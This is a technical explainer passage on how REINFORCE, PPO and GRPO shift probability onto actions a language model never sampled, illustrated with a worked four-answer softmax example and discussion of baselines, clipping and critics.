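# Unsampled actions in policy-gradient training: REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO

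## How a model learns from its own samples

Policy-gradient methods are reinforcement-learning algorithms that train a model on its own outputs. The model produces an output, a reward measures how good it was, and the algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make that output more or less likely. Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the simplest of these algorithms, in 1992. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) followed in 2017 and became the dominant algorithm for training chatbots on human preferences. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), published in 2024, is common for training models that reason at length before they answer.

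REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO collect rewards only for outputs that the model produced. A language model has a vast number of possible answers to any question, and a training step samples only a handful of them. Answers that the model did not try also gain and lose probability during training, although never because of a reward of their own. Practitioners often say that a behaviour becomes more likely only after the model has tried it and earned a reward for it, which is therefore not quite right.

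### Policies, actions and logits

A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in a given situation, and an action is what the policy chooses. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ as $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

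The network does not compute these probabilities directly. It first computes a raw number for each possible action, the logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$, its probability is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the possible actions. The exponentials are always positive and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to every one of them changes nothing. Adding 5 to a single logit changes everything, because that logit sits in the denominator of every action's probability: the action in question becomes more likely and all the others become less likely, even though their own logits have stayed where they were.

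Sampling from the policy means drawing an action at random according to these probabilities. An unsampled action is one the policy could have taken but did not take in the batch of samples used for the current update.

### Rewards and the training loop

A reward is a numerical rating of an action. For open-ended tasks, such as explaining a concept in economics, developers usually train a second model to predict which responses people would prefer and use its output as the reward. For mathematics and programming, they can use a simpler verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check. It is usually 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, though some researchers use −1 instead of 0.

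Lambert gives the example of a model prompted to add up all the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts its final answer in a box, and a short program checks whether the boxed answer is 77. If the task is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the check runs the model's code on a few inputs with known outputs, and the reward is 1 if every test passes. Neither check evaluates the model's reasoning, so a response that reaches 77 through faulty steps gets the same reward as one with sound steps.

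Training with a verifier, a program that checks answers, is a loop of sampling, grading and updating. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on automatically generating practice problems for reasoning models, describes the usual form. The model generates several candidate solutions to a question, and the verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A gradient step, which is a small adjustment of all the parameters at once, then makes the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, and the loop repeats with the updated model. How much a solution's likelihood changes depends on how its reward compares with a reference value called the baseline. Much of the difference between REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO is in how they make this comparison.

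*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports detailed figures for a run of this kind, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each training step, the model generated 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 responses in total. The reward gave equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the response kept to the required format. Over 10,400 steps, the model generated about 5.3 million responses, and its accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run went through its set of questions only 1.6 times, so the model's direct evidence about any one question came from an average of about 26 attempts.

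Training is on-policy when the samples come from the current policy or a very recent copy of it. The theory behind policy gradients assumes the strict version, in which every sample comes from the current policy. Lambert explains that keeping to this would slow training substantially. Reasoning models can need 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for one answer, and much of the hardware would sit idle while the longest answer in a batch finished. Developers therefore run sampling and updating on separate machines and accept slightly outdated samples. DeepSeek made a mild form of the same compromise. Its model generated 8,192 responses at a time, and the researchers split them across 16 successive updates, so the last update used responses from a policy 15 updates old.

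### Single tokens and whole responses

A language model writes one token at a time, which leaves two ways of deciding what counts as an action. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on making this kind of training more stable, defines them side by side. At the token level, each token is an action. The model chooses it from a fixed vocabulary, and the situation in which it chooses consists of the prompt plus all the tokens written so far. At the response level, the entire response is a single action, the situation is the prompt alone, and the episode is over after one choice. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that a task with a single question and a single answer then becomes a contextual bandit, the standard name for a problem in which a learner sees a situation, picks one option, receives a reward and moves on. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine.)

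Both the token level and the response level are used in practice, often in the same program. A verifiable reward is given once per response, and many implementations assign the resulting number to every token in it. But the choice of level greatly affects what counts as sampled.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in its context:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\cdot\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\cdot\,\pi_\theta(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

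The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. Suppose that every token in a response is the model's most likely choice, with a probability of 0.9. A response of ten such tokens has a probability of about 0.35. For a hundred tokens, the probability is about one in 38,000, and only about one in 2,400 sets of 16 samples would contain that exact response. Reasoning models write responses long enough that even a probability of 0.999 per token does not help much. At that probability, a specific response of 10,000 tokens appears about once in 22,000 samples.

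Almost every long response is therefore unsampled, including nearly all the correct ones. A model can still be good at a task, because its success depends on the total probability of all correct responses. For example, it can solve a problem half the time without ever writing the same solution twice. *F-GRPO* (2026) defines the success probability for a prompt as the chance that a sampled response is in the set of correct ones.

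A response that was never sampled can still contain sampled tokens. If it matches a sampled response for its first fifty tokens and then differs, those fifty tokens are sampled actions, and the update acts on them directly. The fifty-first token is an unsampled action in a context that did occur. Every later token follows a context that never occurred in the batch, so it is also unsampled, even if the same words appear elsewhere.

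### Four answers to one prompt

A small example with one prompt and four possible answers, A to D, lets us follow the effect of an update by hand. Each whole answer is one action.

| Answer | Logit | Probability | Correct? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.09 | 0.60 | no | 0 |
| B | 3.40 | 0.30 | yes | 1 |
| C | 2.20 | 0.09 | no | 0 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.01 | yes | 1 |

The model's most common answer is wrong. Of the two correct answers, it gives B fairly often and D once in a hundred attempts. D might be a solution that starts with a method the model rarely uses.

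The expected reward is the average reward over many samples. It equals the sum of each answer's reward multiplied by its probability, which here is 0.30 for B plus 0.01 for D, or 0.31. As *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) notes, when the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, maximising the expected reward amounts to maximising the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. This objective does not distinguish between B and D, so a policy has an expected reward of 1 whether it always answers B, always answers D, or divides its answers between them in any proportion.

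The four logits are independent, so training can change one without changing the others. A real language model has no separate logit for each complete response. All its responses depend on the same parameters, so an update prompted by B could also change D's probability in ways that this example leaves out. The simplification is useful because any change in D's probability must come only from the training algorithm and the softmax function.

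### When someone supplies the answer

In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce them. If the dataset gives D as the answer to this prompt, the training step raises D's probability, even though the model would almost never have produced D unaided. The usual measure of error, the negative logarithm of the supplied answer's probability, is much larger for D (4.6) than it would be for B (1.2) because D is so unlikely.

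The two kinds of training are closer than this contrast suggests. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of the field, show that both follow a gradient of the same form, an average over responses of

$$c(x, y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second factor is the direction to move the parameters to make response $y$ more likely, and the coefficient $c$ determines how far to move and whether to go in that direction or the opposite one. In supervised fine-tuning, the responses come from a fixed dataset and $c$ is always 1. In the simplest version of REINFORCE, the responses come from the model and $c$ is the reward. With a verifiable reward, a correct response has a coefficient of 1 in both cases, so for correct responses the methods differ only in where the response came from.

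When a model learns from its own samples, developers need a way to check answers, which for many problems is far easier than writing good ones. The model can also find solutions that no person would have written. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, on the hypothesis that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explored. However, a model has to produce a correct answer before it can be rewarded for one.

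A reward also provides less information than a supplied answer. If the model samples A and receives 0, it has evidence that A is wrong, but not about which other answer is right. If it samples B and receives 1, it has no evidence about whether D is also right. In 1995, the computer scientist Barto described the simplest case of reinforcement learning as a series of trials in which each action brings an evaluation of that action alone, and observed that such a learner has to try the alternatives to compare them. The four-answer example fits this description. The checker would give D a reward of 1, but it grades only what the model produces, and even a batch of 16 samples contains no D about 85% of the time. What can the model learn about D from a training step in which D is not sampled?

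## REINFORCE: what one sample does to every action

A training step that doesn't sample D provides no information about whether D is correct, but it still changes D's probability and often raises it. Both follow from how REINFORCE estimates the gradient.

### From expected reward to a sampled update

Write $r(y)$ for the reward of answer $y$. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the expected reward is

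$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)$$

Its gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ collects the slopes of $J$ with respect to all the parameters, and points in the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. The rewards do not depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities need differentiating:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)$$

This formula requires the reward of every possible answer. It is also not an average over the model's samples, so sampling cannot approximate it directly. The log-derivative step puts it into a form that sampling can approximate. The derivative of $\log \pi$ is $\nabla \pi / \pi$, which means that $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting this gives

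$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

Each term now includes the factor $\pi_\theta(y)$, the chance that the model samples $y$. The sum is therefore the average of $r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ over the model's own answers. To estimate it, a program samples an answer and multiplies its reward by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$, the answer's score. With a batch of samples, it averages the results.

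Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, defined a slightly more general update, which subtracts a baseline $b$ from the reward:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, a small positive number, and $r - b$ is the advantage, written Adv below. REINFORCE is Williams's acronym for this formula: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the advantage, and the characteristic eligibility is the score.

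Williams proved that the average of this update, over all the answers the policy might sample, is exactly $\eta \nabla_\theta J$, which makes the update an unbiased estimate of that quantity. The proof requires one step size for all parameters and a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer. A single update can still point in a very different direction from the gradient.

The same paper covers tasks in which one reward arrives after a series of choices, such as the tokens of a response. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its score is the sum of its tokens' scores, and the same advantage multiplies each of them. Williams found this version especially slow, because it spreads credit or blame evenly over every choice in the series.

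### The softmax update

In a softmax policy, the log-probability of a sampled action $a$ is

$$\log \pi(a) = z_a - \log \sum_b e^{z_b}$$

Raising $z_a$ slightly increases the first term by the same amount, and the second by $\pi(a)$ times that amount. The slope with respect to $z_a$ is therefore $1 - \pi(a)$. Raising the logit of another action $b$ affects only the second term, so the slope there is $-\pi(b)$. Multiplying by the step size and the advantage gives the update:

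$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\mathrm{Adv}\,(1 - \pi(a)) \qquad \text{for the sampled action } a$$

$$\Delta z_b = -\eta\,\mathrm{Adv}\,\pi(b) \qquad \text{for every other action } b$$

One sample thus changes every logit. Li (2025) points out in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that these changes sum to zero. The other logits together move by the same amount as the sampled action's logit, but in the opposite direction, and each moves in proportion to its action's probability. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) derives the same rule for a language model sampling a token in a fixed context.

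Sutton and Barto's gradient bandit algorithm is this rule in different notation. Albrecht and Herrmann (2024), in *Multi-Armed Bandits*, a set of lecture slides, write it as a single line:

$$H_{t+1}(a) = H_t(a) + \alpha\,(R_t - \bar{R}_t)\,\big([a = A_t] - \pi_t(a)\big)$$

$H_t(a)$ is the logit of action $a$ at step $t$, called its "preference". $A_t$ is the action taken, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the square bracket equals 1 for the action taken and 0 for all others. The baseline $\bar{R}_t$ is the average of the rewards so far. The slides include the current reward in that average, which, strictly speaking, breaks Williams's condition on the baseline. The only effect is to multiply the advantage by $(t-1)/t$, a change that soon becomes negligible.

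The factor $1 - \pi(a)$ makes the update larger when the sampled action was unlikely. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on logic puzzles and found that the size of the gradient from a token was roughly proportional to one minus the token's probability.

### When the model samples B

The exact gradient for the four-answer example is easy to compute, because we know all the rewards. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, give the average softmax update, which corresponds to a slope of

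$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a} = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - J\big)$$

For D, this is 0.01 × (1 − 0.31) = 0.0069. For B, which is equally correct, it is 0.30 × 0.69 = 0.207, or thirty times as much. Even with full information about the rewards, gradient ascent raises the logit of a common correct answer much faster than that of a rare one.

REINFORCE estimates these slopes from samples. The table shows how one sample changes each logit when there is no baseline, so the advantage equals the reward. The step size is 1 to keep the numbers readable.

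| Sampled answer | Chance | Reward | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C | Change in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | −0.60 | +0.70 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.01 | 1 | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.09 | +0.99 |
| Average | | | −0.186 | +0.207 | −0.0279 | +0.0069 |

When the model samples B, D's logit falls by 0.01, although D is correct and the exact gradient would raise it. Averaged over many samples, the update still matches the exact gradient. The model samples D 1% of the time, and each such sample raises D's logit by 0.99, which adds 0.0099 to the average. It samples B 30% of the time, and each such sample lowers D's logit by 0.01, which subtracts 0.0030. On average, D's logit rises by 0.0069.

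The average update favours D, but only the one training step in a hundred that samples D provides evidence in its favour, and that step provides a great deal. Suppose D were wrong. The expected reward would then be 0.30, and the exact slope for D would be 0.01 × (0 − 0.30) = −0.0030 instead of +0.0069. In the table, only the row for D would change, because its reward would be 0 and the update would vanish. The whole difference between the two slopes therefore comes from the 1% of draws in which the model produces D.

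### When the model samples A

Without a baseline, sampling a wrong answer has no effect when its reward is 0. Now subtract a baseline of 0.31, the policy's expected reward, and suppose that the model samples A. The advantage is 0 − 0.31 = −0.31. A's logit falls by 0.31 × 0.40 = 0.124, and all the others rise:

- B's logit rises by 0.31 × 0.30 = 0.093.
- C's logit rises by 0.31 × 0.09 = 0.0279.
- D's logit rises by 0.31 × 0.01 = 0.0031.

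C's logit rises nine times as much as D's, although C is wrong and D is right, because the sizes of the increases depend only on how likely each answer already was. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, warn of this effect in language models, where "inaccurate tokens may be unintentionally boosted" when training penalises a sampled token.

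### From logits to probabilities

A falling logit does not always mean a falling probability, because the softmax function compares each logit with all the others. For a small step, *Distillation as Probability Transport* (2026) gives the conversion

$$\Delta\pi(c) \approx \pi(c)\,\Big(\Delta z_c - \sum_j \pi(j)\,\Delta z_j\Big)$$

The sum is the probability-weighted average of the logit changes. An action becomes more likely if its logit change is above this average, so an action whose logit falls can still gain probability if the logits of more likely actions fall further.

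The next table applies this to the example, with the same baseline of 0.31 but a smaller step size of 0.1. It shows the changes in probability, in percentage points, calculated with the full softmax formula.

| Sampled answer | Advantage | A (60%) | B (30%) | C (9%) | D (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.31 | −0.48 | +0.41 | +0.06 | +0.005 |
| B | +0.69 | −1.85 | +1.80 | +0.04 | +0.009 |
| C | −0.31 | +0.43 | −0.07 | −0.35 | −0.011 |
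| D | +0.69 | −0.63 | +0.30 | +0.22 | +0.104 |

D gains probability when the model samples A or B, which together account for 90% of draws. When the model samples B, D's logit falls slightly, but A's falls sixty times as much. Because A has most of the probability, the drop in its logit raises the probabilities of C and D as well as B. When D is not sampled, it loses probability only if the model samples C. The penalty on C raises D's logit, but it raises A's by more.

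*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026), a paper on training a model with feedback from a stronger one, writes the change for any token as a product of the advantage, the token's current probability and a "coupling term" between that token and the sampled one. Combining the softmax update with the conversion formula gives this term explicitly. For an unsampled action $c$ and a sampled action $u$, the result is

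$$\Delta\pi(c) \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Adv}\,\pi(c)\,\Big(\sum_j \pi(j)^2 - \pi(c) - \pi(u)\Big)$$

Li calls the sum of squares the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples are identical. In the example it is about 0.46. The unsampled action's probability moves in the opposite direction to the sampled one's if $\pi(c) + \pi(u)$ is greater than this, and in the same direction if it is less. For D and A the total is 0.61, so penalising A raises D. For D and B it is 0.31, so rewarding B also raises D.

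The formula holds only for small steps. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, sampling B would lower D's probability from 1% to 0.97%.

The total probability of all the unsampled actions is more predictable. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives the corresponding first-order change for the sampled token. For a softmax policy, this change is the advantage multiplied by a non-negative quantity. An action that turns out worse than the baseline has a negative advantage, so it loses probability, and the unsampled actions together gain exactly what it loses.

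The gain goes mostly to actions that were already likely. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that a penalty raises the logit of the most likely alternative token more than any other. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) adds that a stronger penalty never spreads probability more evenly among the unchosen tokens, and generally concentrates it. When the model samples A in the example, D's probability rises, but its share of the probability held by B, C and D falls from 2.50% to 2.48%.

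A rise in probability is therefore poor evidence that an answer is good. Averaged over all four possible draws, the wrong answer C gains 0.020 percentage points per step and the correct answer D gains 0.006. The exact gradient has the same effect, because the main change early in training is A's shrinking probability. C's gain is temporary. Once A has lost most of its probability, C's logit no longer falls more slowly than the probability-weighted average, so C starts to shrink too.

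### The exact claim

A REINFORCE update depends on the current policy, the sampled actions, their rewards and the baseline. With these fixed, the rewards of unsampled actions have no effect. If the baseline stays at 0.31, changing D's reward from 1 to 0 leaves the first three rows of the probability table unchanged. D's reward can influence D's probability only through draws of D. However, D's probability rises in two of those rows even though D was not sampled, so the common claim that an action rises only after the model has sampled it and earned a reward is too strong.

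The condition about the baseline matters because 0.31 is the exact expected reward, and 0.01 of it comes from D. If D were wrong, the exact figure would be 0.30. But a training program does not have the exact figure. It estimates the baseline from rewards it has already collected, so D's reward can affect the baseline only if D has been sampled. PPO makes this estimate with a critic, and GRPO uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. In a real network, shared parameters also change D's probability, but these changes do not depend on D's reward either.

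The estimator uses D's reward only when D is sampled, but it is still right on average. Mei and colleagues show that the update without a baseline is the same as an exact gradient step on a list of estimated rewards, in which every unsampled action gets 0 and the sampled action gets its actual reward divided by its probability. If the model samples B, the estimates for A, B, C and D are 0, 3.33, 0 and 0. If it samples D, they are 0, 0, 0 and 100. D has a 1% chance of being sampled, so its estimate averages 1, which is its true reward.

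The zeros are placeholders for unsampled answers, which nobody has graded. *BroRL* (2025), a paper on sampling more responses per prompt, uses the same convention. It divides tokens into sampled correct, sampled incorrect and unsampled, and gives the unsampled ones a reward of 0. When the model samples B, the estimated rewards average 0.30 × 3.33 = 1 under the policy. D's logit falls because its placeholder of 0 is below that average.

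A baseline changes the placeholder from 0 to $b$. With a baseline of 0.31, each unsampled action gets an estimated reward of 0.31, and the sampled action's estimate is 0.31 plus its advantage divided by its probability. When the model samples A, that estimate is 0.31 − 0.31/0.60, or about −0.21. The policy-weighted average of the estimates is then 0, so B, C and D are above average and their logits rise.

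Dividing by the probability compensates for an action being rare, however rare it is, but not for it having a probability of exactly zero, a case Albrecht and Herrmann ask their students about. The model never samples such an action, and the softmax update for its logit is −Adv × 0, so the algorithm can't raise its probability above zero. A softmax policy with finite logits avoids this case in theory, because all its probabilities are positive.

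### What a baseline changes

A baseline does not change the average update. It adds $-b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$ to the update for each sample, and the average of this term is

$$-b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = -b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = -b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In the example, a baseline lowers D's logit by 0.99$b$ in the 1% of samples that select D and raises it by 0.01$b$ in the other 99%, so the baseline's average effect on the logit is zero.

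The baseline does change the individual updates. People usually add one to reduce the variance of these updates, which is the average squared distance between a one-sample update and the exact gradient. For the four logits together, a baseline equal to the expected reward, 0.31, reduces the variance from 0.194 to 0.077. A baseline of 0.50 would reduce it further, to 0.057. Williams noted that the variance-minimising baseline is harder to estimate than the average reward, and that in early simulations it had sped up learning only slightly.

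A baseline also determines which samples count as successes. Suppose the checker gave 6 for a correct answer and 5 for an incorrect one. Without a baseline, sampling A would have an advantage of 5, so A's logit would rise although A is wrong. The average update would be the same as before, because draws of B and D would have an even larger advantage. But each single update would raise the logit of whichever action was sampled.

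In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) call this committal behaviour and show that variance does not explain it. They compared pairs of baselines equally far above and below the variance-minimising value, so that both gave the same variance. Their test problem had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the initial policy strongly favoured the worst one. With the lower baseline, the policy settled quickly on one action, which in some of the 15 runs was the second-best. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action, though sometimes more slowly. A high baseline makes negative advantages more common, and these move probability away from the action just tried.

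These runs used natural policy gradient. For a softmax policy, this variant divides the sampled action's update by the action's probability, so it takes much larger steps after rare actions. In a simpler problem, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, Chung and colleagues found that 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the wrong action at three increasing step sizes. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise attributes the benefit of a baseline in this variant more to less aggressive updates than to lower variance.

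Mei and colleagues proved that, in ordinary REINFORCE with a softmax policy and independent logits, the probability of the best action approaches 1 if no two actions have the same average reward and the step size is small enough. This holds with or without a baseline, although Williams had expected that REINFORCE with positive rewards and no baseline could settle permanently on the worse of two actions. Convergence can take a very long time if the best action starts out rare.

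A baseline can even make that wait longer. Mei and colleagues ran simulations with ten actions in which the best one started with a probability of 2% or 3%, and the average-reward baseline slowed learning. The policy mostly sampled a mediocre action, so the baseline settled near that action's reward. When the policy did sample the best action, its advantage was small and its logit rose less than it would have without a baseline. Likewise, one draw of D raises its logit by 0.99 without a baseline and by 0.68 with a baseline of 0.31. If the model learns to answer B almost every time, its expected reward approaches 1, and with that as the baseline, a draw of D barely raises D's logit.

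## PPO: reusing samples, clipping and the critic

REINFORCE uses each batch of samples for one update and then discards it. Long responses are slow to generate, so developers want several updates from each batch. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for this purpose. PPO adds a rule called clipping, which limits how far the repeated updates push the probability of a sampled action. It usually takes its baseline from a critic, a second model that predicts the expected reward. Clipping slows the rise in a rare action's probability even after the model has sampled it. The critic allows PPO to change the policy when every sample has failed, which moves probability to ungraded actions.

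### The clipped objective

Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that generated the batch and $\pi_\theta$ the current policy, which starts out identical and changes with every step. For each sampled action $a$, PPO computes the probability ratio

$$\rho(a) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}$$

A ratio of 1.1 means that the action has become 10% more likely since the model sampled it. In a language model the actions are usually tokens, and each ratio compares a token's probabilities in the context where it occurred. PPO then maximises the average, over all the sampled actions, of

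$$\min\big(\rho\,\mathrm{Adv},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\mathrm{Adv}\big)$$

The first term, $\rho\,\mathrm{Adv}$, grows when an action with a positive advantage becomes more likely or one with a negative advantage becomes less likely. In the second term, the clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$ and any below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the value that Schulman and colleagues suggest, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Because PPO takes the smaller of the two terms, improvement beyond the limits doesn't raise the objective further, but a change for the worse relative to the old policy always lowers it.

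An unsampled action has no ratio and no advantage, so it does not appear in the objective. Its probability changes only through the softmax function and the network's shared parameters, as in REINFORCE.

The gradient of $\rho$ is $\rho\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$. Within the limits, each sampled action therefore contributes

$$\rho\,\mathrm{Adv}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

On the first step, every ratio is 1 in theory, so the update is the same as REINFORCE with an advantage. In large training systems, the first ratio is only roughly 1 because one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. The ratio is least reliable for rare tokens.

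### Four steps from one sample

Suppose the batch is a single draw of B from the four-answer example, with an advantage of 0.69 and a step size of 0.1. The table shows the policy after each PPO step.

| Steps taken | Ratio for B | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 9.00% | 1.000% |
| 1 | 1.06 | 58.2% | 31.8% | 9.04% | 1.009% |
| 2 | 1.12 | 56.2% | 33.7% | 9.05% | 1.017% |
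| 3 | 1.19 | 54.2% | 35.7% | 9.05% | 1.024% |
| 4 | 1.26 | 52.1% | 37.9% | 9.03% | 1.028% |

After the fourth step, B's ratio is above 1.2, so the gradient is zero and a fifth step would not change the policy. All four steps use the same evidence, that B earned a reward of 1. D's probability rises at each step, whether or not D is correct. Reusing a batch changes the policy more but adds no evidence about the other answers.

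Developers of language models often split a large batch across several updates instead, as DeepSeek did, using each response in only one. The policy has changed by the time the last responses are used, so some of their ratios may already be outside the limits. A rewarded token whose ratio is too high at that point contributes nothing to any update.

### When clipping removes a gradient

Clipping sets a sampled action's gradient to zero if the advantage is positive and the ratio is above $1+\epsilon$, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio is below $1-\epsilon$. For example, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action has an advantage of −0.31 and its ratio has fallen to 0.7, the unclipped term is −0.217 and the clipped term is −0.248. PPO uses the smaller term, which here is the clipped one. It stays constant under small changes to the parameters, so its gradient is zero. If the ratio had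 risen to 1.5, the unclipped term would be −0.465 and the clipped term −0.372. PPO would then use the unclipped term, and its gradient would continue to lower the action's probability.

D's gradient is zero because nobody graded D, so it never had a term in the objective. After four steps, B's gradient is also zero, because the policy has already moved so far that moving further would not increase B's term. Clipping B also stops B's sample from affecting D, because that effect was part of B's gradient.

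Clipping "removes the incentive" for moving the ratio outside the limits, as Schulman and colleagues write, but the probability can still go past them. In the table, the fourth step began with B at 35.7%, just below the 36% at which clipping takes effect, and ended at 37.9%. Other samples can raise an action's probability further. If the batch also contained a draw of A, the penalty on A would keep raising B's probability after B's own gradient had vanished. Lian (2025) notes in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* that the objective is flat beyond the limit, so it does not pull the policy back.

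Even this loose limit greatly improves performance. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks to control seven simulated robots. They scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result for each robot gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, and −0.39 without clipping or any other limit.

The steps in language-model training are much smaller, but Qi and colleagues found that a limit was still necessary. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve sometimes, and the methods without a limit eventually collapsed. Blocking further penalties on tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5 was enough to stabilise training. The blocked penalties made up no more than 0.5% of the updates. A fall that large moves at least half of the probability in that context to other tokens,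 about which the sample provides no evidence.

### Why rare actions rise slowly

Limiting the ratio lets a likely action gain far more probability than an unlikely one. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training reasoning models, gives the example of two tokens with positive advantages and $\epsilon = 0.2$. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which is above 1, so clipping never limits its increase.

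The four-answer example shows the same imbalance. B gained 7.9 percentage points before its gradient became zero. If the model had sampled D instead, with the same advantage and step size, D's ratio would have passed 1.2 after two steps, when its probability was only 1.23%.

*DAPO* reports that the tokens stopped by the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. It raises that limit from 1.2 to 1.28 so that the probabilities of rare tokens can rise further in an update. It keeps the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it was expected to push the probabilities of rare tokens to zero.

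The effect of the higher limit compounds over many rounds, where a round is one batch and all the steps taken on it. Suppose an action starts at probability 0.01, the model samples it and earns a reward for it in every round, and its ratio ends each round exactly at the upper limit. With a limit of 1.2, its probability after $n$ rounds is $0.01 \times 1.2^n$, which first exceeds 0.5 at $n = 22$. With a limit of 1.28, this takes 16 rounds. In practice it could take more rounds, because a model rarely samples a 1% action in every round, or fewer, because a step can overshoot the limit.

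The evidence for raising only the upper limit is mixed. In *DAPO*, raising it in a partly improved version of GRPO increased accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38% and kept the policy's entropy higher, meaning that probability stayed more evenly spread. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and removed the limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing just the upper limit preserved entropy but barely sped up learning. Removing just the lower one made early learning much faster, but performance later dropped as entropy collapsed. Removing both worked best. Rare tokens therefore seem to benefit from looser limits in both directions, partly because training can then lower the probability of bad ones quickly.

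A larger fixed $\epsilon$ cannot solve the problem for every token. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *BandPO* that a token with probability 0.08 would need an $\epsilon$ of about 5 to gain 0.4 in one round, which would place no upper limit on a token at 0.8. Their method computes separate limits for each token from a single bound on how much the whole distribution may change. Qi and colleagues limit the change in the token's probability instead of the ratio. Under their rule, a move from 0.0001 to 0.01 counts as small although its ratio is 100, and a move from 0.99 to 0.80 counts as large although its ratio is 0.81. Chen and colleagues make the limits wider for unlikely tokens and narrower for likely ones. All of these methods still need a sample of the rare token, because they change only how far PPO moves the probability of an action it has already graded.

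### The critic

A critic takes a prefix $s$, the prompt plus the tokens so far, and outputs a value $V(s)$, which estimates the average reward the policy will earn from that point. With rewards of 1 and 0, an ideal critic would output the probability that the model goes on to answer correctly. Training moves the critic's predictions towards the rewards that sampled responses earned, so the value for one prompt can reflect rewards from earlier batches and from similar prompts. The success probability that the critic is estimating also changes whenever the policy does, as *TPPO* (2026) points out.

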